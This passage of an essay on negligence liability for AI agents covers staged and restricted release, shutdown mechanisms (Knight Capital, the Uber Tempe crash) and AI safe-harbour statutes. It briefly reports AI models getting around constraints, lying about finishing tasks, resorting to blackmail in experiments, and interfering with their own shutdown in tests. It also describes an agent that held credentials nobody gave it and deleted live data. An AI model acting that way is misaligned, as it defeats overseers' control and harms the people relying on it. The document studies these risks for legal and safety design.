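If one of the November cars had hit a construction worker, Waymo could have shown that it had twice scaled back its deployment and had changed its software. The worker's lawyer would have replied that the company knew about this danger by then, and would have asked what evidence it required before letting the cars return. Millions of miles on open roads would be of little help, because the relevant number is how many closures the updated cars had handled correctly. Even after 300 closures without an error, a 1% failure rate would still be possible, and at that rate a fleet that passes hundreds of closures a week could drive into several.

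Waymo's low crash rate would not settle the case either. A driver with an excellent record is still negligent if he ignores a closure sign, and a company can make roads safer on average while neglecting a danger it could cheaply have fixed. As a condition of the next return, California sensibly requires Waymo to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards.

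In August 2023, California regulators let Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. In October, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused it of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business the following year.

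IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles but could not calculate a crash rate, because Cruise had not published its mileage. Companies testing other kinds of agent likewise cannot calculate a failure rate if they record every failure but not how many tasks the agent attempted.

### The duty to keep watching

Some faults appear only after wide release, so a company that stops monitoring an agent at that point will miss them. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

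English law can require a manufacturer to act on what it learns about a product after selling it. In *Walton v British Leyland* (1978), a wheel came off an Austin Allegro and the people inside were badly injured. The maker already knew that Allegros were losing wheels but had told only its dealers. The judge held the maker negligent for not recalling the cars. US courts usually require only a warning. They generally hold a manufacturer liable over a recall only if a regulator ordered it or the manufacturer undertook one itself and did it carelessly.

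The American rule makes much less sense for an agent that the developer still runs on its own servers than for a machine that a company sold years ago and can no longer trace. The developer decides each day to keep the agent running, and a court could apply the ordinary duty of reasonable care to that decision. Waymo owns its cars, so it could send the June update to the whole affected fleet within two weeks. Similarly, under the EU's new product liability directive, a manufacturer generally cannot escape liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the cause was a software update, or a missing safety update, within its control.

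Switching an agent off is a separate precaution from monitoring it, and reasonable monitoring does not always require it. NHTSA recorded in 2026 that Waymo tightened the weather restrictions on its cars and updated their maps while it developed a permanent fix for a problem with flooded roads. The coding company could withdraw its agent's permission to delete live data but still let it write code.

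### Restricted release of powerful models

In 2026, developers also used restricted release to keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals. Anthropic announced in April that one of its newest models had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Ramakrishnan, the company gave a powerful model to selected parties first, including organisations responsible for critical infrastructure. Early access lets defenders repair their systems before attackers get a similar tool.

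In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that pass requests on some sensitive topics to a less capable model. Its November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share an underlying model. Fable 5.2 also has strong safeguards and is generally available, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI has a similar programme for cybersecurity, in which users verify their identity and some researchers can join only by invitation.

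These arrangements help a developer argue that it took care against foreseeable misuse, but they also make it very difficult to deny that it foresaw the misuse. Once a developer has decided that a model is too dangerous for the public, it must check applicants properly and protect the model from theft. To widen access later, it needs a better reason than that a few months have passed. Evidence that the defenders have fixed the worst vulnerabilities would be such a reason.

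Vetting users does little to prevent accidents. An agent used by a reputable hospital can still give a critical patient too low a priority, so a developer that restricts access to prevent crime still needs a trial to look for malfunctions.

### People who never agreed to the trial

Zhao and colleagues note that live trials expose people to the risk that the company is trying to measure, and some of those people gain nothing from the product. Unlike a volunteer who accepts the risk that a coding agent will damage a test project, a pedestrian in San Francisco never accepted the risk of meeting a driverless car.

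Waymo responds that delaying release also harms people. It cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled the release of driverless cars and found that introducing them when they were slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This argument is strong once a company has good evidence that its cars are safer. It cannot justify the first trial, before anyone knows whether they are, and it does not apply to an agent replacing a process that already works well.

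In many US states, a defendant can reduce or defeat a negligence claim by proving that the plaintiff knowingly accepted the risk, but a pedestrian who just crossed the street has not done so. Calling a release a "trial" therefore does not lower the care the company owes to strangers. If anything, the company should take more precautions at this stage, because it knows less about the agent. Waymo tested with human drivers behind the wheel before it removed them, and after California's November ban it went back to testing on freeways with specialists in the driver's seat. A hospital could likewise let an agent rank patients for a few months while staff keep using their own list, then compare the two rankings.

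### Internal use is not a harmless first stage

The coding company's plan starts with its own engineers. For frontier developers, internal use may be one of the riskier stages, even though it seems cautious because no customer can be hurt. Ramakrishnan explains that these developers deploy their most powerful models internally, mainly to speed up and automate AI research. They also use models to test and monitor other models, and may one day use them to trade on financial markets. An agent doing this work may need much broader access to the company's code and computers than a cautious company would give a new customer.

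Ramakrishnan cites a 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which developers said they had seen models get around constraints and lie about finishing tasks. In artificial experiments, models have gone as far as blackmail, though he acknowledges that researchers disagree about what such experiments prove. But there is also a theoretical reason for concern, because training models on long tasks may reward strategic planning, including deception. And one internal test has led to an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face.

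The victims of an internal failure may be strangers to the developer. They would have to rely mainly on negligence, because the developer has not sold or distributed the model. The developer could hardly defend itself by saying that it had not released the model, since the victims would be claiming that it failed to contain the model.

Internal use is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears. A developer's engineers write clear instructions, notice odd behaviour quickly and know how to repair any damage, so 3,000 tasks completed for them without incident may be a poor guide to how the agent will behave for a customer such as a dentist. Before engineers connect a new model to the company's own systems, they should test it in isolation, with made-up data and no credentials that work outside the test environment.

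## Shutdown mechanisms

Limits, audits and trials will miss some failures, so a company also needs a way to stop an agent that is already doing damage. A shutdown takes several steps:

1. A person or an automatic monitor notices that something is wrong.
2. Someone with authority decides to stop the agent, or a preset limit triggers the stop.
3. The company revokes the agent's credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, and ends the programs that run it.
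4. The company stops any other agents that this one started.
5. Staff leave the work in a safe state, for example by recording which payments have gone out so that nobody sends them twice.

Shutting down an agent requires both revoking its credentials and ending its programs. A scheduled task may keep running after the main program ends, and an agent may hold credentials that nobody gave it, as the agent at PocketOS did.

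A simple formula shows why speed matters:

loss = h × (n + d + s) + F

Here h is the harm per minute, and n, d and s are the minutes needed to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent. F is irreversible damage that happens too fast to interrupt. At PocketOS, F was nearly the whole loss, because the deletion took nine seconds. If a hospital's agent misranks patients for a month before anyone realises, almost all the delay is in n, so a faster off switch would prevent little of the harm.

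### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its automated trading system. The system was a conventional program rather than an AI agent, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failed shutdown in unusual detail.

Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that signaled to this code when a customer's order was complete, and nobody had tested the code since. When the market opened, the server began filling 212 small customer orders repeatedly, making four million trades in about 45 minutes.

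| Step | What it requires | What happened at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An alert that reaches someone who will act on it | The system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but they did not generally read such messages |
| Decide | A person with authority, and a rule about when to stop | Senior staff saw large positions building up at the open but had no guidance on when to disconnect |
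| Cut off access | A quick way to disconnect the system | Knight stayed connected while technicians looked for the fault |
| Contain the rest | A list of everything else that could fail in the same way | Technicians removed the new software from the seven good servers, which activated the old code there too |
| Make safe | A plan for unfinished work | Knight still had about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions to unwind |

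Knight lost an average of about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, a stop after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million and saved about $409 million. The SEC order gives only totals, so the actual loss in the first five minutes could be quite different. It may have been smaller, because the attempted repair later spread the fault and large positions are harder to sell without moving the price, but it may also have been larger, because trading is usually heaviest just after the open. Even if Knight lost money at three times the average rate in those five minutes, stopping then would have saved more than $300 million. If someone had acted on the emails, which began at about 8:01 a.m., Knight could have fixed the fault before trading started at 9:30.

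Under the Hand formula, a mechanism that reliably stopped trading within five minutes would be worth about $409,000 a year to a firm with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a failure like Knight's. Knight would have had difficulty arguing that an automatic stop was impractical, because one of its trading groups already had one for certain strategies. The account that collected the unwanted shares also had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. At their average rate of growth, the positions would have passed the limit in about a second.

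Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that kill switches suit AI agents, because somebody must specify the triggering events in advance, and agents often work in situations that nobody anticipated. Knight's case partly answers this objection, because a cap on the firm's total position would have stopped the trading without anyone predicting that a technician would miss a server. The objection is stronger when no single number tracks the harm. For example, an agent that slowly misleads customers may never exceed any limit on money or volume, and only a person or another monitor that reads its messages could catch it.

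### The rule Knight broke

The SEC found that Knight had violated Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. Since 2011, this rule has required brokers with direct access to exchanges to maintain controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. The controls must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, as well as orders that appear to be mistakes or duplicates. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

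Knight had no procedure for halting its order system when it behaved abnormally. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings, in the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

The order's reasoning is close to that of a negligence judgment, though the order is not one. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. It changed that desk's system but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. A plaintiff could have argued that the earlier loss gave Knight notice of the general danger.

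Outsiders would still have found it difficult to sue because their losses were purely financial. Knight's trades moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices.

### No switch, a broken switch and a late stop

A company that runs a fast or powerful agent with no means of stopping it has left out an obvious precaution. But PocketOS would probably fail on causation if its only complaint were the lack of an emergency button, because nobody could have pressed one in time.

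A system can also have a shutdown switch that doesn't work. Mukherjee and Chang note that by 2026, commercial coding tools routinely let one instruction launch a team of subordinate agents. A switch that stops only the original agent may leave the others running. Some of the governance specialists Elsayed and Jones interviewed feared that agents would keep giving themselves tasks with no clear owner to shut them down.

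The specialists wanted an inventory of agents and their owners, and a map of the other agents and tools each agent connects to. With these, a company would know what else to stop in an emergency. A company usually cannot shut down another firm's agent, but it can cut off that agent's access to the company's systems.

Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so a shutdown mechanism should work even if the agent interferes. The bank or cloud provider that receives an agent's commands can refuse them no matter what the agent does. A company should also rehearse the shutdown on test systems and time it.

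Failing to use a working switch in time is a different kind of carelessness, and jurors may have some sympathy for the people involved. In *Rivera v. New York City Transit Authority* (1991), where a subway train hit a man on the tracks, New York's highest court explained that the law makes allowances for people who must act in a sudden emergency they did not create. Knight's technicians might have benefited from this rule, but Knight had a weaker claim to it because the company had given them no procedure to follow.

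An employee may also hesitate to shut an agent down because a false alarm would be expensive and embarrassing. A written threshold helps, such as an instruction to disconnect the agent first and investigate afterwards once losses pass $1 million. If managers see an agent destroying customers' data and let it continue so they can meet a deadline, a jury could treat the delay as recklessness.

### The safety driver in Tempe

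Some companies rely on a person to stop the system. On 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel of a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the collision.

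| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detected the woman |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver would have had her in view |
| 2.1 | By the NTSB's calculation, full braking from this point would have avoided the crash |
| 1.2 | The software concluded that a crash was imminent |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up from her phone, which was streaming a television show |
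| 0.02 | She began to steer |

The software never identified the woman as a pedestrian. Its classification of her changed between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. After each change it did not use her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path.

Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, in case the danger was a false alarm. After that second, the car would not brake hard unless doing so could prevent the collision. Uber relied on the driver to act, but a driver who had waited for the software to identify the emergency would have had almost no time to react.

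The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. The investigators also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency. Other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the conduct of the pedestrian, who had drugs in her system and was crossing outside a crosswalk.

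Uber should have known from research on automation that one bored person couldn't be relied on to stop the car. The NTSB concluded that people are "very poor" at monitoring automated systems for failures, and that they get worse as failures become rarer. Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

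Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo, the car's maker, had built in, because Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber later changed its radar frequency so that the two systems could run together, restored the second operator and installed cameras that raised an alert when the driver looked away.

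No court decided whether Uber had been negligent. Uber quickly settled with the woman's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reported.

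If the family had sued, federal law would have barred them from using the NTSB report as evidence, so they would have needed other proof of the same facts. They would have had a good case on foreseeability, because Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and the company trained its operators to expect people crossing mid-block. As in *Benavides*, the driver's distraction would probably not have broken the chain of causation, because a second operator and automatic braking would have guarded against that danger.

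A company that appoints someone to watch an agent should test how well that person does the job. It could introduce a harmless fault without warning and time the response. If the person takes ten minutes to notice and the agent can do serious damage in one minute, the company needs an automatic stop as well.

### When stopping causes harm

Some agents do work that cannot safely stop at once. If a hospital turns off its scheduling agent overnight, new patients may arrive with nobody to prioritize them. Abruptly stopping an agent in a power system could cause a blackout. In such cases, the formula needs another term for the harm people suffer between the shutdown and when a person or another system takes over.

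Suppose a power company uses an agent to balance supply and demand, and a fault makes the agent damage equipment. Engineers need an hour to repair it.

| Response | Cost per minute | Cost over the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the agent running | $20,000 | $1.2 million |
| Stop it and cause a blackout | $50,000 | $3 million |
| Stop it and switch to a simple rule-based controller | $1,000 | $60,000 |

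If the company has no backup controller, its operators are right to leave the faulty agent running, and a plaintiff who argues that they should have shut it down should lose. The stronger argument is that the company had made shutting the agent down too dangerous. In this example, a backup controller saves $1.14 million per failure, so if such a failure happens once in 20 years, the controller is worth up to $57,000 a year.

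A safe fallback also saves time, because people decide faster when stopping has few consequences. For the hospital, the fallback could be the last list a doctor approved, with staff ranking new arrivals by hand. This takes few resources, but staff need to practise it, or they may forget how before they need it.

Fallbacks can be dangerous. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023 was trying to pull over, which is usually sensible after a collision. Gardhouse and colleagues add that engineers can return a system to a safe state only if one exists, and there may be none after an agent has done something irreversible.

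Deployers usually know more than developers about what will happen when an agent stops. A developer that shuts down a model for every customer at once could disrupt hospitals that it doesn't know are using the model. It should tell customers in advance that a shutdown might happen, so that they can prepare a fallback, and give notice of a particular shutdown when the danger leaves time to do so.

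### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require a means of stopping some AI systems. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Their providers, usually the developers, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much.

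These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

| High-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring and education | From 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
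| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already in use |

Many agents will fall outside Article 14. A general coding agent like Cursor would probably not count as high-risk, even if it could delete a lot of data. The hospital's agent might count, for instance if it decided which emergency patients to treat first.

Gardhouse and colleagues also identify a gap between the duties of providers and deployers. A provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, but the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to carry them out. The deployer must still assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system and suspend it if certain risks appear. A deployer that ignored the provider's shutdown instructions might therefore comply with the Act but would struggle to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care.

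### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. The bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training, the model itself and every modified version under the developer's control. The developer's written safety protocol would have had to describe when the developer would do this.

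The bill would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed the ability to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run such models. But developers would not have had to stop copies outside their control, so the shutdown requirement would have had little effect on a model whose weights anyone could download.

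Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. SB 53, which California enacted the following year, does not require a shutdown capability, as SB 1047 would have. A plaintiff in California must therefore persuade a jury that a reasonable developer would have built one.

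## How far precautions reduce liability

If a company's AI agent hurts someone despite spending limits, an audit or an off switch, the jury may find that the company took reasonable care, in which case it owes nothing. If the jury thinks the company should have done more, these precautions can still lower its share of the fault. They also make it harder for the plaintiff to prove the recklessness that punitive damages usually require.

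Suppose the chemical warehouse's agent orders an oxidiser from the new supplier, and the fire that follows costs the neighbours $5 million. They sue the warehouse company and the agent's developer in a state where each defendant pays only its own share. A jury might reach these results.

| What the warehouse company did | Possible verdict on the company | What the company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Had a chemist approve every order and tested the new supplier's catalogue | Not careless | Nothing |
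| Had a chemist approve every order but skipped the test | Careless, 30% at fault | $1.5 million |
| Did neither | Careless, 70% at fault | $3.5 million |
| Did neither, after two small fires | Reckless, 80% at fault | $4 million plus punitive damages |

In England, the company might have to pay all $5 million in every row except the first, so a smaller share of the fault would help it only if the developer had money to contribute.

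Precautions also reduce liability by preventing accidents. The chemist's approval step cuts the yearly chance of a fire from 2% to 0.5%. Suppose it also cuts the chance of losing a lawsuit over a fire from 80% to 30%. If the company pays the full $5 million whenever it loses, its expected liability falls from $80,000 a year to $7,500. An approval step that impressed jurors just as much but prevented no fires would still cut expected liability to $30,000. A company can therefore profit from safety measures that only look good, unless courts and legislatures examine precautions closely before giving credit for them.

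### Precautions against the wrong danger

In the English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a storm washed a cargo of sheep overboard. The shipowner had broken a rule that required pens on deck, and pens would have saved the sheep. The owner of the sheep still could not rely on the breach, because the rule existed to stop animals from spreading disease.

Similar reasoning limits how far a defendant's precautions reduce its liability. A developer may have excellent safeguards against prompt injection, but they don't help it against a claim by a customer whose database the agent deleted when no attacker was involved. US courts also generally don't let a defendant prove that it was careful on one occasion by showing that it is careful in general.

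Precautions unrelated to the harm give a developer some defense against punitive damages, which depend on whether it consciously disregarded people's safety. A developer that spent heavily on several known dangers and underestimated another looks careless at worst. This defense fails if its engineers had warned managers about the danger that caused the harm.

### Custom and voluntary standards

Defendants often argue that they followed industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the owner of tugs without working radios argued that radios were not yet standard on coastal tugs. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is often reasonable, but held that an industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Some tugs had radios, and he thought the owners who had not installed them were too slack.

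Custom is still useful evidence. A precaution that no competitor uses may be impractical, or nobody may have thought of it. If most competitors use it, a company that left it out will have to explain why. Companies' precautions for AI agents still vary about as much as tug owners' use of radios did in 1928. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios in August 2026 that norms about reasonable AI safety practices were still emerging, which makes carelessness harder to prove. But he thinks negligence law can push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

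US courts usually let jurors hear that a defendant followed a voluntary standard, such as NIST's risk management framework, but the jury may still decide that reasonable care required more. Industry standards are often compromises among the companies they apply to. Government safety rules normally set only a minimum, so obeying one does not prove reasonable care, though in many states breaking one is enough to prove carelessness.

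In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), workers in knitting factories had lost some of their hearing at noise levels below the 90-decibel limit in a 1972 official code of practice. The UK Supreme Court held that ordinary employers could reasonably rely on the code until the late 1980s, but that two larger companies that understood the risk better should have acted several years sooner.

When an AI agent causes harm, following a recognised standard should protect some parties from liability more than others. A dentist who follows one when setting up an appointment agent has probably taken reasonable care. A frontier developer often knows about dangers before the people who write the standards do, so following those standards should protect it much less.

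### From evidence to immunity

A legislature can give precautions more weight than a court would. Suppose that in January an auditor certifies that a hospital's scheduling agent meets an industry standard. In March, a medical journal reports that agents of this type misjudge urgent heart cases, which the standard does not cover. In June, the hospital's agent makes this mistake and a patient dies. The certificate's effect on liability would depend on the kind of protection the statute provides.

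| Protection | Effect of the certificate | The family's position |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | The jury may consider it | The family can answer with the March report, and the jury decides |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court starts from the conclusion that the hospital took reasonable care | The family must produce evidence of carelessness, and the March report may be enough |
| Affirmative defence | The hospital wins if it proves that it met the standard | The family probably loses, unless the certificate was wrong |
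| Immunity | The hospital is not liable for harms of the protected kind | The family loses, unless an exception such as recklessness applies |

A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care adds little, because a plaintiff in a negligence case must prove carelessness anyway. It matters mainly if the statute requires stronger proof than usual, or if jurors are swayed when the judge tells them about it. An affirmative defence is much more powerful. The hospital must prove it, but if it does, the jury never decides whether a reasonable hospital would have reacted to the March report.

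### What the statutes provide

Ohio's cybersecurity statute is the only one of the several US statutes often described as safe harbours for AI companies whose current text lets a private defendant defeat an injured person's claim.

| Statute | Status in December 2026 | Who may sue | Claims covered | Effect of precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Attorney general only | Breaches of its rules on automated decisions | Compliance is no defence to claims under other laws |
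| Texas H.B. 149 | In force since January 2026 | Attorney general only | Breaches of its bans, mostly on intentional misuse | Presumption of reasonable care; defences for companies that find their own violations |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026; criteria for verifiers due by 2028 | Anyone who could sue already | Any claim that AI caused harm | An audit is relevant evidence |
| Ohio Chapter 1354 | In force since 2018 | Anyone with a tort claim | Breaches of personal data blamed on poor security | Affirmative defence |

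Colorado came closest to a general safe harbour for AI. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care, with a rebuttable presumption that companies following the Act's other rules had done so. Only the attorney general could have enforced it. The state replaced the Act in May 2026, weeks before its effective date, and Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms that the Act will never apply. The new law drops the duty of care, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

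The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Companies must tell people about the technology, keep records, and offer human review of a bad result where that is commercially reasonable. It gives individuals no new right to sue but leaves existing claims intact, including product liability claims. If someone sues under the state's discrimination laws, the court must divide fault between developer and deployer, and neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the law.

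The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* contains a rebuttable presumption that a person "used reasonable care as required under this chapter". The phrase "under this chapter" makes the presumption nearly useless to a company sued for negligence, because that claim does not arise under the chapter. The chapter's main bans cover intentional conduct, such as building a system to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully, so a careless company would rarely violate them.

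Texas also protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through testing, including simulated attacks, or through feedback from others. Following NIST's framework, which lawyers often mention as a defence, protects a company only if it also found the violation through an internal review. Read literally, these provisions do not require the company to fix the problem, though one that does so within 60 days of the attorney general's notice avoids a lawsuit. A separate provision protects a company when somebody else uses its system in a forbidden way.

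### California's retreat from a shield

The safe harbour proposed in SB 813 went from strong to weak. According to Pillsbury, the April 2025 proposal would have given developers an affirmative defence against certain claims if an approved private body had certified their systems. The website BillTrack50 describes a 2025 version with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. A committee held the bill back in May 2025.

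The version that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 provides neither. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that AI caused harm. Failing to meet such a standard does not by itself create liability. A state agency must set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 2028, but companies do not have to hire one.

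This clause adds little to the ordinary rule, since most judges would already treat a proper audit as relevant. It refers to the fact that a company had an audit, whatever the auditor found, so a plaintiff should be able to use a bad report as readily as a defendant can use a good one. The audits that the law defines check controls needed to comply with state law, and some of those controls may have nothing to do with the accident.

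A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reported. Illinois went further in July 2026 and became the first state to require independent audits of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026). From 2028, frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must have an outside auditor check their compliance with the state's act every year. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Such an audit gives a developer evidence of care, but a damaging report could help a plaintiff who obtained it.

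### Ohio's cybersecurity defence

Ohio's statute provides a real safe harbour. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1354.02*, a company qualifies if it creates, maintains and follows a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The programme's scale can depend on the company's resources, so a small clinic need not match a bank. A company that qualifies has a defence, under *Chapter 1354*, to any tort claim that its failure to use reasonable security led to a breach of personal information.

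The law firm Tucker Ellis notes that the company has to prove its programme conforms, and that the statute doesn't penalise companies without one. IAPP's *Ohio’s Data Protection Act* lists limits on the defence, including that the claim must arise in tort. A customer could therefore still sue for breach of a contract that promised better security.

Suppose a hospital's agent reads a malicious email and sends patients' records to a thief. If the patients sue in tort in Ohio, the hospital could win by proving that its security programme met the statute's requirements, even if the jury thought it careless to let the agent read outside email. The defence would probably not cover an incident like the PocketOS deletion, because the statute defines a data breach as someone gaining access to data and acquiring it. It also would not help a hospital whose agent ranked patients wrongly.

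### Arguments for safe harbours

The main argument for a safe harbour is that companies need to know in advance what the law expects. Fathom points out that courts set the standard of care only after somebody is hurt, and that the people who decide it lack technical expertise. By the time a case ends, AI may have changed so much that the verdict is no use to developers. Fathom would have experts keep the standards up to date and independent organisations check compliance. Fathom has an interest in this model, since the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names it as the source of the bill.

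*The T.J. Hooper* partly supports Fathom, because the appeal court decided the case in 1932, four years after the storm. But the decision was useful long after tug owners had bought their radios, because other industries learned from it that they could not escape liability just by following common practice. A verdict about PocketOS might likewise establish that companies must protect live data from an agent's mistakes, whichever model they use.

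A safe harbour also gives companies a reason to pay for audits they might otherwise avoid. Lawyers who defend companies tend to favour them. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* praises Ohio's defence and the broader protection in Utah and Tennessee. More laws like these would benefit the firm's clients and companies that sell audits.

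### Arguments against them

Standards can become outdated, as the hospital example shows. Ohio addresses this by giving companies a year to adapt after a framework changes. That delay may be tolerable for password rules, but the Replit and PocketOS deletions happened nine months apart, so an agent standard could be out of date before its next revision.

The people who write the standards or check compliance with them may also favour the companies. SB 813 requires the state to include engineers from competing AI companies in its working groups. Their expertise is necessary, but they share an interest in standards that their products already meet. The law bars verifiers from accepting fees that depend on the result, but it allows the assessed company to pay them at market rates and does not stop the company from choosing them. In Gujarat, auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported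 false readings.

The most serious objection is that a safe harbour can leave an injured person without compensation. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have freed frontier developers from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for causing more than $1 billion in property damage (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). A developer would have qualified if it had published a safety plan and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. According to BillTrack50, a developer could also have met the bill's safety requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's.

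Under these thresholds, a merely careless developer could have owed compensation for a $900 million fire but nothing for a $1.1 billion one. The law would have protected people least from the largest disasters, which developers already have too little reason to prevent because they cannot pay for them.

OpenAI supported the bill, and a spokesperson said its approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card", although the shield would have served both companies' short-term financial interests. It backed SB 3261, which would have made developers liable for certain injuries to children. Weil, who has helped lawmakers draft bills that increase developers' liability, called the first bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior said it would be very hard to prove that a company intentionally caused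 an AI disaster.

OpenAI later changed its position. Its executive Chris Lehane said that the company's blanket support had been an oversight and that it had never supported the shield, according to Askhoma's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI then endorsed SB 315, the audit law that Illinois enacted.

### Rewards and penalties that still compensate victims

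Connecticut's data breach law offers a better compromise. It lets victims sue and recover their losses, but generally rules out punitive damages against a company with adequate security. A similar rule for AI agents would reward companies that accept audits, and victims could still recover their losses. The reward would be modest, since careful companies seldom face punitive damages.

A legislature could also penalise companies that avoid scrutiny. Ramakrishnan suggests making a developer pay extra damages if it negligently injures someone without having hired competent, independent outsiders to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, its directors might also be personally liable.

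If the same rule applied to deployers and doubled the damages, the warehouse company without an approval step would face another $80,000 a year in expected liability, more than the $60,000 price of an audit. With the approval step, the rule would add only $7,500, so the company could still reasonably skip the audit. Unlike a safe harbour, the penalty gives the strongest incentive to audit to the companies most likely to cause harm.

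Another of Ramakrishnan's suggestions goes further than *The T.J. Hooper*. If a developer wrongfully caused a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that at least one comparable developer used, it would owe penalties or extra damages, provided the precaution could plausibly have prevented the harm. This would encourage developers to copy each other's best ideas. A developer that expected its competitors to lobby against a costly safeguard might be less willing to adopt it first, but this drawback seems minor.

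### Strict products liability

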